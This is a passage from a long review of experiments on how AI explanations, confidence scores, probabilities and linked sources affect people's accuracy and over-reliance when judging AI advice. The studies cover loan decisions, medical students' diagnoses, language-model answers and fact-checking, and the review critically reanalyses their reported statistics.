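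A second analysis, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), did find a difference. It combined data from the loan experiment and an experiment on job applications to compare local explanations, which cover a single verdict, with explanations of how the model works in general. The bar chart is local, and Cau and Spano counted the if-then rules as general.

When the AI was right, people decided correctly more often with local explanations and with high AI confidence. The published coefficients imply these rates:

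| AI's confidence | General explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

The two effects nearly add up, and their interaction was not significant (p = .73). But the estimate is imprecise, so an interaction as large as the effect of local explanations would also fit the data. Everyone in this analysis saw a confidence score, so the interaction concerns whether the score was high or low, not the effect of adding a score to an explanation.

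When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, local explanations reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among those with a high need. Cau and Spano suggest that people who like thinking engaged more deeply with the explanation and used it to justify the AI's wrong answer. This would count against overload as the cause, because over-reliance increased among the people who mind effort least.

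The finding is fragile, though, because it rests on 133 decisions and a p-value of .041. The text reports over-reliance among people with low need for cognition as 28% with general explanations and 11% with local ones, while the coefficients imply about 81% and 62% for the job applications. Both pairs of figures show less over-reliance with local explanations, but the mismatch between them makes it hard to say how big the effect was.

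In the loan study, Cau and Spano recommend combining explanation styles so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Cau and Spano (2025) came closer to testing this in the job-application experiment, which they describe in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Participants could request explanations, which should spare them unnecessary reading. One of the four explanation types combined statistics about the training data with explanations of the model. It did not differ significantly from the others in accuracy or over-reliance, and participants' need for cognition made no significant difference either.

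### Ratings, time and gaze

Ratings are the most direct way to measure how much effort people feel they are making, but they don't show why the effort was high or low. A loan decision can be difficult because the applicant is a borderline case or because the explanation is confusing. A low rating can mean that the display is clear or that the person ignored most of it. The loan participants rated every decision, but the clinicians gave one rating for ten images, which can hide a few very demanding ones.

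Decision time is as ambiguous as people's ratings of their own effort, although it doesn't depend on their judgement. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that clinicians took longer at level 4 because the fuller explanations increased cognitive load. In the other paper, Rezaeian and colleagues interpret longer times with low confidence scores as a sign of caution. Both interpretations are plausible, but we can't tell from decision time alone whether a clinician was confused or careful.

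The nurse-rostering experiment recorded gaze, but these two experiments did not. Gaze shows where attention goes, so it is useful for detecting split attention. Someone who keeps looking back and forth between a highlighted phrase and a document is probably trying to connect them, though gaze doesn't show whether they succeed.

None of these studies shows that cognitive load causes the loss from stacking explanations. Among the clinicians, accuracy fell without any rise in reported mental demand, so it isn't clear that load and the loss even occurred together. In the loan experiment, adding explanations caused no clear loss of accuracy for load to explain. Kalyuga and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they assigned apprentices to formats at random and both learning and load ratings supported their predictions. But they measured load rather than controlling it, so another difference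 between the formats could have affected both learning and load ratings.

A direct test would vary the reviewers' mental load while keeping the aids the same. Researchers could ask half the reviewers to remember a seven-digit number while they work, and within each half show some people a simple display and others a full one. If overload is the cause, the full display should do worse relative to the simple one among reviewers who are remembering a number than among those who are not.

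## Medical students: explanations with and without probabilities

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave medical students AI advice with or without probabilities, and with or without a written explanation. This factorial design let them measure an interaction, which the breast-cancer and loan experiments could not do. The paper reports that probabilities made misleading explanations more harmful, but the evidence for this is weak.

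### Fifteen cases and two sets of beliefs

The participants were 257 students in their fourth to sixth year of medical school in Wuhan. Each worked through 15 cases, each with five possible answers, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The cases came from a bank of 817 that Chinese medical schools and examiners use. The advice came from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken and which answered 73.4% of the whole bank correctly.

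Students first divided 100 percentage points among the five answers according to how likely they thought each was. They then saw the AI's advice and divided the points again. They earned up to 2 yuan for each division, under a rule that made honest reporting the best strategy. A student who put 60% on the right answer and 40% on another earned 1.68 yuan, while a student who was certain of a wrong answer earned nothing.

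Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the probability a student assigned to the right answer, so an accuracy of 12% doesn't mean that 12% of students chose correctly. A student who spread the probability evenly across the answers would score 20%.

A random card draw put each student in one of four groups of 64 or 65. Two groups saw a single recommendation, such as diagnosis B. The other two saw probabilities, such as 70% for B and 30% for A. Within each pair, one group also got a short explanation of the clinical reasons for the advice.

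The registered plan for the experiment, *Belief Updating under AI Advice* (Khanna, 2025), describes the groups as receiving one suggestion or two. The probability format therefore combined a confidence score with a second candidate answer, which could be right when the first was wrong. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

The students made 2,827 decisions with correct AI advice and 1,028 with incorrect advice, which works out to exactly 11 and 4 per student. If every student saw the same 15 cases, all the results about AI errors come from only four cases.

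### A model of persuasive explanations

Khanna and colleagues start from a student who gives the AI's answer a probability p before seeing the advice. The AI is right with probability μ = 0.73, and its mistakes fall equally on the other four answers. By Bayes' rule, the student should then believe the AI's answer with probability

pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4]

A student who starts at 30% should move to 82%. An explanation adds a factor of exp(λq) to the weight of the advice:

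pμ·exp(λq) / [pμ·exp(λq) + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4]

Here q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the student. With λ = 1 and q = 0.7, the factor is about 2, and the student who started at 30% ends at 90%.

The model assumes that q is the same on average for right and wrong advice, because the AI writes its explanation from its own answer without knowing whether that answer is right. The student therefore ends at 90% confidence in the AI's answer in both cases. The explanation has moved 8 points to that answer from the other four, which include the right answer when the advice is wrong. An ideal reasoner would ignore q, knowing that it doesn't predict whether the advice is right, which amounts to setting λ to zero.

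Explanations of right and wrong answers may not be equally good. In the trivia tournaments, a language model tended to rate explanations of right answers higher. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of chest X-rays, found that explanations helped when they and the AI's advice were both correct or both incorrect. Accurate explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, and faulty ones undermined the benefit of correct advice. A reviewer who checks an explanation carefully can therefore still be misled if the explanation is accurate but the verdict is wrong, or the reverse.

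### What explanations did to beliefs

When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points (95% interval 4.9 to 7.7). When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points (1.8 to 8.0). The AI was usually right, so explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall. Regressions that allow for differences between students give similar effects of +6.0 and −4.4 points.

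The effects depended heavily on the student's first answer. The starting values in this table come from an earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, *AI Transparency Paradox*:

| First answer | AI's advice | Accuracy before advice | After advice alone | After advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
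| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations mattered most when the advice contradicted the student. Students who had the right answer and then received wrong advice lost about 44 points from the advice alone, and a further 14.4 points if it came with an explanation. Most of the over-reliance would therefore have remained without the explanation.

The averages also imply that students' first answers were right in about 60% of the cases where the AI was right, but in only about 30% of those where it was wrong. Like the people who predicted incomes in Zhang and colleagues' study, the students tended to struggle with the same cases as the AI. In most cases where the AI was wrong, students would therefore have been wrong even if they had kept their first answer.

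Khanna and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to infer how accurate a student must have assumed the AI to be. By their formula, a student who moves from 30% to 85% behaves as if the AI were 77% accurate, although they report 85% for this example. When the AI was right, students with explanations treated it as 88.2% accurate, which is why the abstract says they overrated it by 15.2 points. Students without explanations already treated it as 83.9% accurate, so the explanations added only 4.3 points. When the AI was wrong, students treated it as 79.2% accurate with explanations and 75.8% without.

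Calling all of this over-reliance is too harsh. Students were told only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so assuming 80% was consistent with the instructions. The calculation also treats the AI's mistakes as unrelated to the student's, although the two tended to occur on the same cases. People sometimes give AI advice too little weight, as radiologists did in an experiment described in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026).

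Explanations also made students more certain. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by adding up the squares of the five probabilities, which gives 0.2 for an even spread and 1 for complete certainty. With explanations, certainty rose from 0.890 to 0.922 when the AI was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. A reviewer who feels more certain of a wrong answer is presumably less likely to ask for a second opinion.

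The further claim that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad is less convincing. It rests on the finding that explanations increased the change in students' beliefs more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But students' beliefs changed more after wrong advice even without explanations, and an ideal reasoner's beliefs could too. Right advice more often confirms what a student already thinks, so the student has less reason to change their beliefs.

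### Did probabilities make explanations more harmful?

The four displays gave these accuracies:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Single recommendation and explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' performance by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and by 6.6 points with probabilities. Khanna and colleagues call this a perverse interaction. They had expected probabilities to make students more cautious, and they suggest that an explanation instead turns an uncertain signal into a convincing story. In their earlier draft, they presented the same eight averages mainly as a sign that the effect of explanations was robust across formats.

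When the AI was wrong, the interaction was 11.6 − 7.3 − 18.2 + 10.4 = −3.5 points. The published standard errors of the two explanation effects, 2.1 and 2.4 points, combine to a standard error of about 3.2 for the interaction. This gives a 95% interval from about −10 to +3, which includes zero. When the AI was right, the interaction was −0.6 points, with an interval from about −3.5 to +2.3.

Only the loss with probabilities was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it differed from the loss with a single recommendation. The measured loss with a single recommendation was 3.1 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is compatible with a true loss of 6. The probability group also had more accuracy to lose, since it started from 18.2%, compared with 10.4% for the single-recommendation group.

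Khanna and colleagues test the interaction directly, but they use the AI's implied accuracy rather than the students' own accuracy. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised its implied accuracy by 8.0 points if it gave probabilities and lowered it by 1.4 points if it gave a single recommendation. The interaction is significant only at p < .10. They also classify the advice differently in this test, counting 649 decisions with wrong probabilistic advice, compared with 516 in the accuracy results. This may be because advice with two candidate answers is harder to label as right or wrong.

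Another check is belief revision, the distance between a student's first and final probabilities. Explanations changed beliefs somewhat more with probabilities than without, but the difference was not significant when the AI was right, when it was wrong, or overall. Khanna had registered the size of belief changes as a primary outcome but did not register a prediction about an interaction.

Khanna and colleagues also write that explanations and probabilities together produced the greatest over-reliance. Their own figures for wrong advice don't support this. With explanations, students treated the AI as more accurate than it was in 76.2% of decisions with probabilities and 77.0% of decisions with a single recommendation. Without explanations, the figures were 63.5% and 75.8%. On this measure, probabilities reduced over-reliance and adding explanations almost eliminated that reduction, but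 the combination was no worse than a single recommendation with an explanation.

When the AI was wrong, students were more accurate with explained probabilities, putting 11.6% on the right answer, compared with 7.3% for those with an explained single recommendation. The 95% interval for this 4.3-point difference runs from about 0.4 to 8.2. A designer who already shows explanations therefore has no reason here to remove the probabilities to help students catch errors. However, accuracy was 3.9 points lower with the probabilities when the AI was right. Some of the benefit when the AI was wrong may also come from the second candidate answer.

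The finding that holds up is that showing probabilities did not cancel the harm of explanations. Among students who saw probabilities, explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points when the AI was wrong (interval about 2 to 11).

Students resisted wrong advice best when they saw probabilities without an explanation, but this display had the lowest overall accuracy. Compared with an explained single recommendation, accuracy was 10.9 points higher when the AI was wrong and 9.9 points lower when it was right. The AI gave 11 right verdicts for every 4 wrong ones, so showing probabilities alone would be the better choice only if a point of accuracy mattered at least 2.5 times as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Even then, it would be a poor safeguard, because under all four displays students given wrong advice put less than 20% on the right answer, which is worse than if they had spread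 their points evenly.

### Able but unsure students

Khanna and colleagues also divided students at the median in two ways. Competence was the accuracy of their first answers, and confidence was how certain those answers were on the scale from 0.2 to 1. The last column weights the two effects by how often the AI was right and wrong:

| Students | AI right, without → with explanation | AI wrong, without → with explanation | Net effect (points) |
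|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and confident | 91.6% → 96.6% | 18.4% → 12.5% | +2.1 |
| Competent but unsure | 87.9% → 91.5% | 22.4% → 10.0% | −0.7 |
| Less competent but confident | 81.8% → 96.7% | 8.6% → 4.9% | +9.9 |
| Less competent and unsure | 85.3% → 90.1% | 10.6% → 7.6% | +2.7 |

With explanations, competent but unsure students lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong, more than any other group. They had resisted unexplained wrong advice best, and explanations removed that advantage. But the interval for the loss runs from about 3 to 22 points, and the net effect, estimated at −0.7 points, could easily be a gain. Khanna and colleagues report it as a gain of 1.0 point in their discussion.

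It is also uncertain whether explanations harmed competent but unsure students more than others. In the regression, their loss was 9.3 points larger than that of less competent, unsure students, with a standard error of 6.3. I would expect some difference, because only students who start with the right answer can be talked out of it. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 15.5% among the quarter of students with the most accurate first answers, and from 9.2% to 6.6% among the least accurate quarter. Khanna and colleagues list a net loss of 2.0 points for the top quarter, but their published effects, +4.2 and −10.0, give a net gain of 0.4.

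The large gain for less competent but confident students has a similar explanation. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer has a lot to gain from changing it, and bare advice had moved this group least towards the right answer. Khanna and colleagues compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves. The difference between confident and unsure students was significant when the AI was right, but the analysis was exploratory and needs repeating.

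Other experiments give mixed results on the role of expertise. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations reduced their accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly improve it. Explanations may therefore expose beginners like these to harm without helping them as much.

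Practising doctors may be less vulnerable. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) studied 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was wrong. This counts against Khanna and colleagues' suggestion that busy practitioners would be more susceptible than medical students.

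Xu and colleagues also found that both groups did worse with wrong advice if they saw the AI's suggestion first. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study always gave their own probabilities before seeing any advice, so the harm could be greater in a workplace where the AI's suggestion is on the screen from the start.

### Explaining only some of the advice

If explanations help in some cases and harm in others, an obvious idea is to show them selectively. Khanna and colleagues simulated several such policies, using this formula for the gain over never explaining:

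gain = 0.73 × effect when the AI is right + 0.27 × effect when it is wrong

They conclude that selective policies beat explaining everything, and they use this to argue against a universal duty to explain, which they attribute to the EU's AI Act. But the published gains for the selective policies cover only the decisions that come with an explanation. The last column corrects this by counting a gain of zero for all the others:

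| Policy | Effect when AI right (points) | Effect when AI wrong (points) | Share of decisions explained | Published gain (points) | Gain over all decisions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always explain | +6.3 | −4.9 | 100% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Explain when the AI's confidence is above 85% | +6.8 | −2.5 | 52% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Explain only to less competent students | +7.6 | −3.4 | 50% | 4.7 | 2.3 |
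| Explain only when the AI is right | +6.3 | 0 | 73% | 6.3 | 4.6 |

Averaged over all decisions, both practical policies do worse than always explaining. The last policy is an unattainable ideal because it requires knowing when the AI is right. Its published gain of 6.3 points leaves out the factor of 0.73. Including it lowers the gain to 4.6 points, slightly less than the published gain for explaining only to less competent students. A practical policy should not do better than one with perfect foresight, which suggests that the published gains are not comparable.

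Khanna and colleagues also estimate the policies' value in money, assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. On those assumptions, a gain of 3.3 points would be worth about $182 billion, a hundred times the $1.82 billion they report. Both figures depend on treating a one-point shift in a student's stated belief as if it prevented one error in every hundred diagnoses.

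Withholding explanations fails in the simulation because the policies withheld them where they still helped on average. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong, so they raise average accuracy wherever the AI is right more than 44% of the time. The confidence threshold hardly separated good advice from bad, since the AI was right in 74.4% of cases above it, which implies about 72% below it. The more competent half of students also gained about 2 points from explanations, so withholding them from that half would lower overall accuracy.

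Selective explanation could still make sense with a confidence score that predicts errors better. In the earlier draft's example, the AI was assumed to be right in 91% of its most confident cases, which made up 45% of the total. It would then be right in about 59% of the rest, which is above the break-even accuracy of 44%, so explanations would help there if every point of accuracy counted equally. But if a point lost to an AI error mattered three times as much as a point gained elsewhere, the break-even accuracy would rise to 70%, and withholding explanations in the less confident cases would be better.

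## Answers from language models: explanations combined with sources

The medical students could not look anything up, so they judged explanations using only their own knowledge. People who ask a language model a question can often check the answer against web pages, because many chatbots and AI search engines provide links. A linked page may contain facts that the answer leaves out, so links might protect people from a persuasive but wrong explanation.

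### Eight versions of one answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources on 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered each question first, with replies the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity.

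Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, on randomly assigned questions. Kim and colleagues preregistered the experiment, publishing the design and planned analysis before collecting data.

| Theta's answer | Outcome | Neither aid | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed with Theta | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
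| Right | Answered correctly | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | Agreed with Theta | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Wrong | Answered correctly | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, and this difference was statistically significant.

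Without any aids, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. Participants also didn't give their own answer before seeing Theta's, so some of this agreement probably reflects what they already believed.

When Theta was wrong, sources alone were the best display. Adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points (95% interval roughly 2 to 16). When Theta was right, adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, they would make more correct decisions with both aids than with sources alone once the model was right more than 57% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would decide correctly in 74% of cases with both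 aids and 69% with sources alone. But they would still catch only 23% of the model's errors with both aids, compared with 32% with sources alone.

### Less than the sum, perhaps

The table gives an interaction for accuracy of 79.9 − 78.2 − 73.4 + 67.2 = −4.5 points when Theta was right, and 23.1 − 17.2 − 31.8 + 21.8 = −4.1 points when it was wrong. Each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 95% intervals run from about −14 to +5.

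In their own tests, Kim and colleagues likewise found no significant interaction between explanations and sources for agreement or accuracy. They also found no three-way interaction, which would mean that the effect of combining the aids depends on whether the answer is right. Their experiment is much larger than most of the earlier ones, but it could still have missed a moderate interaction of either kind.

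The interaction between explanations and sources was significant for all four self-reported outcomes: confidence, two ratings of Theta's reply, and whether participants wanted to ask a follow-up question. This is partly because ratings could not go above the top of the scale. When Theta was right, participants rated how well it justified its answer at an average of 2.58 out of 7 without aids, 5.52 with an explanation and 4.45 with sources. The average with both was 5.99, whereas adding the two gains would have given 7.39, which is above the maximum.

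People's ratings of Theta's justifications would be a poor guide for a designer. When Theta was wrong, people who saw both an explanation and sources made more mistakes than people who saw only sources, but they rated its justification higher (5.44 out of 7, compared with 3.90). They were also more confident in their answers than people who saw neither.

### Search results with an explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had already tried a similar combination with 80 crowdworkers in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Participants judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia facts to fool others. One group saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program, another saw an explanation that ChatGPT wrote based on those paragraphs, and a third saw both. ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, a model that is now very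 old, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly:

| ChatGPT's verdict | Neither aid | Passages | Explanation | Both | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 87% | −18 |
| Wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 43% | +3 |

When ChatGPT was right, the interaction was clearly negative, with an interval from about −31 to −5. Some of that was unavoidable, because adding the two separate gains would have taken accuracy to 105%. When ChatGPT was wrong, the interval was about −19 to +25, so the result is only weak evidence about whether passages weaken the effect of a bad explanation.

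Si and colleagues conclude that adding an explanation to the passages brought no benefit. It raised accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 11 when ChatGPT was wrong, and neither change was significant. Weighted by how often ChatGPT was right, this is an overall gain of about 4 points. With only 16 people per display, the experiment is too small to distinguish a modest gain from none. It also can't confirm the introduction's claim that adding passages significantly reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, since the paper's own test of the rise in accuracy from 35% to 43% gave p = .15.

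Two features of the displays complicate the comparison. People who saw only passages did not see the AI's verdict, so adding an explanation also added a verdict. Only the combined display had citations linking the explanation to particular passages, so, as in the quizbowl and bird experiments, the combination included something that neither aid had alone.

A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the ordinary explanation was right. People most often chose the side that seemed more convincing, which fails when the model invents a good argument. For example, ChatGPT supported a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by making up his place in a ranking.

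### Does an explanation crowd out reading?

A persuasive explanation can make a source seem less worth opening. Suppose the AI labels the tram claim false, and an editor thinks this verdict has a 60% chance of being right. The transit authority's annual report would settle the question, so opening it would raise the editor's chance of a correct decision by 40 percentage points. A fluent paragraph about exaggerated passenger figures then raises the editor's confidence in the verdict to 85%. By the editor's estimate, opening the report would now add only 15 points, which may not seem worth several minutes of searching. If the AI writes equally fluent paragraphs for its wrong verdicts, the extra confidence is unjustified, and the editor skips the report when it would have corrected an error.

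An explanation can also look like a summary of the source, which makes reading the source feel redundant even if the explanation is wrong.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, few people opened the links even without an explanation. When Theta was wrong, participants opened at least one link in 27.9% of cases with sources alone and in 22.1% with both sources and an explanation. Across right and wrong answers combined, the drop was not quite significant (p = .086). Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they could.

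When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. This 12.8-point difference may overstate the benefit of opening a link, since more careful people probably open more of them. Explanations reduced link-opening by 5.8 percentage points. Even if opening links accounted for the whole difference, that reduction would lower accuracy by only 0.058 × 12.8, or about 0.7 points. Adding an explanation actually lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, so most of the loss must have had another cause. Most likely, explanations persuaded people who wouldn't have opened a link anyway.

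*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on such systems, interprets Kim and colleagues' results as separating cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that make it look more authoritative. The distinction is useful, but sources may also have helped in ways other than enabling checks. When Theta was wrong, people who didn't open the links were still right 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. This gap could be due to chance, or the web addresses themselves could have given people hints, as they did for the participant who complained that none of the sources were about gorillas.

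Si and colleagues found no sign that people read less when they had an explanation as well as the passages. Participants took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages, 1.0 with an explanation and 2.7 with both. Most of those with both said they had based their judgement on the passages. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, participants with both were 11 points less accurate than those with only the passages.

### When the evidence is one click away

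Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made sources easier to reach in *Show me the evidence*. Their experiment also appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, and the AI's verdict was wrong on half of them. For each claim, participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen. They decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

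Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation quoted or summarised parts of the evidence.

| Display | Opened every document | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
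| Explanation of the certainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

In this study, people did read less of the sources when they had explanations. But their use of the AI's verdicts did not differ significantly between the groups, and explanations did not significantly increase over-reliance. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation or a single document often gave people enough information, and that explanations focused on the evidence made mistakes easier to notice. Some participants said they spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanation.

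The experiment can't show that the evidence prevented over-reliance, because every group had it. A group with explanations but no documents might have done just as well. The task also differed from Kim and colleagues' in that participants who were unsure could choose to do more research without penalty, instead of having to pick an answer.

Warren and colleagues first asked people to judge whether each claim was true. In early trials, participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. Reviewers with good evidence and enough time may therefore not need the AI's explanation.

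### Passages or explanations for checking a document

Reviewers often have to check an AI's answer against one document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

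Irons and colleagues report how often people accepted the answers and how often they judged them correctly. If exactly 30% were wrong, those two figures determine the middle columns of this table:

| Display | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 26% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 19% | 83.1% |
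| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 60% | 80.8% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but people who saw an explanation missed far more errors. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, hardly changed. It was about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanation. The explanation mainly made people more willing to accept any answer, while the passages made them slightly more suspicious.

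*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) argues that research on over-reliance has lacked a formal measure of whether a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Trust ratings would not have revealed the problem here, because people trusted the explanations about as much as the passages or the article.

The instructions probably made matters worse. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not, but they had asked the model to justify the answer it was given. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, but it must often have defended one. Participants who believed that a second AI had independently confirmed an answer had good reason to accept it. The 60% figure therefore shows how harmful a one-sided explanation can be when people mistake it for a check. Ordinary explanations may do less damage.

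Nobody saw passages and an explanation together. Irons and colleagues suggest that a mixed display might reduce over-reliance, but their experiment doesn't test this.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

People can sometimes catch an error without opening a source. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share just under half.

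People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The difference was significant, but it involves only three questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons. People agreed with wrong answers that had no explanation 73.2% of the time, which was not clearly different from the rate for contradictory explanations.

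In Si and colleagues' study, too, participants who saw only a wrong explanation but still judged the claim correctly had most often noticed a contradiction (40.7% of cases). In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then said that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. When participants also had passages and judged correctly despite a wrong explanation, they relied on contradictions in only 15.9% of cases and on the passages in 63.5%.

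Reviewers can't count on contradictions in an explanation to reveal a wrong answer, because a model can write more consistent explanations and still be wrong just as often.

### Hedged answers and mismatched citations

The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but a chatbot can also cite pages that have nothing to do with its answer. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park (2025) gave each answer either a supporting citation or an unrelated one, and began some answers with the warning "I'm not sure".

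The pilot study had only six participants. They opened the source in 70% of cases with the warning and 30% without it, which is a large enough difference to justify a bigger study. The interaction is a different matter:

| Citation | No warning | Warning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer | 63.3% accepted | 56.7% accepted | −6.6 |
| Unrelated | 60.0% accepted | 50.0% accepted | −10.0 |

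Sohn and colleagues describe the larger drop for unrelated citations as an interaction. Each percentage is based on 60 decisions, so the two drops differ by two decisions.

The published figures imply that, when people never opened the source, they accepted about 99% of answers with unrelated citations but only 62% of those with supporting ones. This is odd, because people who hadn't looked at the source should have had little way of telling the two apart. The paper also doesn't report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether the warning improved decisions.

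### Why the results differ

Three of the experiments compared sources alone with sources plus an explanation. The last column shows how many more errors people made on wrong verdicts when they also had the explanation. For Warren and colleagues, the figure is for explanations of the verdict, and each use of a wrong verdict counts as an error.

| Experiment | Where the sources were | Did the explanation refer to them? | Extra errors (points, rough 95% interval) |
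|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | On other websites, behind links | No | +9 (2 to 16) |
| Si and colleagues | On the screen, in ten paragraphs | Yes | +11 (−5 to 27) |
| Warren and colleagues | On the same screen, in two documents | Yes | +4 (−4 to 12) |

The most obvious difference is how easily participants could reach the sources. Kim and colleagues' participants had to leave the page and search a website, and they rarely did. Warren and colleagues' participants only had to click on a box, and 205 of the 208 opened at least one document.

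Their explanations also showed people what to look for. Readers can check a quotation from a document in seconds, and a misquotation is a warning sign. Theta's explanations didn't mention its links, so readers had to work out which page might confirm which statement. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot highlights the exact data that support its claim. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation.

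Visible sources and citations were not enough in Si and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the passages were hard to check. Each claim came with ten paragraphs of 188 words, almost 1,900 words in total, and people spent only 2.7 minutes on it, so they must have skimmed. Each claim also depended on at least two different sentences, and in 18.5% of cases the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence. ChatGPT's explanation was less reliable in those cases too, since it was based on the same passages, so when one aid was poor, the other was likely to be poor as well.

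These differences are plausible causes, but the results may disagree less than they seem to. The three intervals overlap, and all of them are consistent with an explanation adding about 7 points of error in every case. An experiment to test whether access and citations matter would have to vary both while keeping the questions and explanations the same. It is also unclear whether the results hold for professionals, since all these participants were volunteers or paid online workers, unlike the trained raters who later tried ten displays for fact-checking.

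## Fact-checking AI outputs: ten versions of one assistant

Most of the experiments so far compared a few ways of helping a reviewer, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten displays, ranging from no help to everything an AI fact-checker had produced. The reviewers were paid online workers who judged whether sentences written by a Google chatbot were accurate. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, call their aim amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI, even AI that is better at the task than they are.

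### The sentences and the checker

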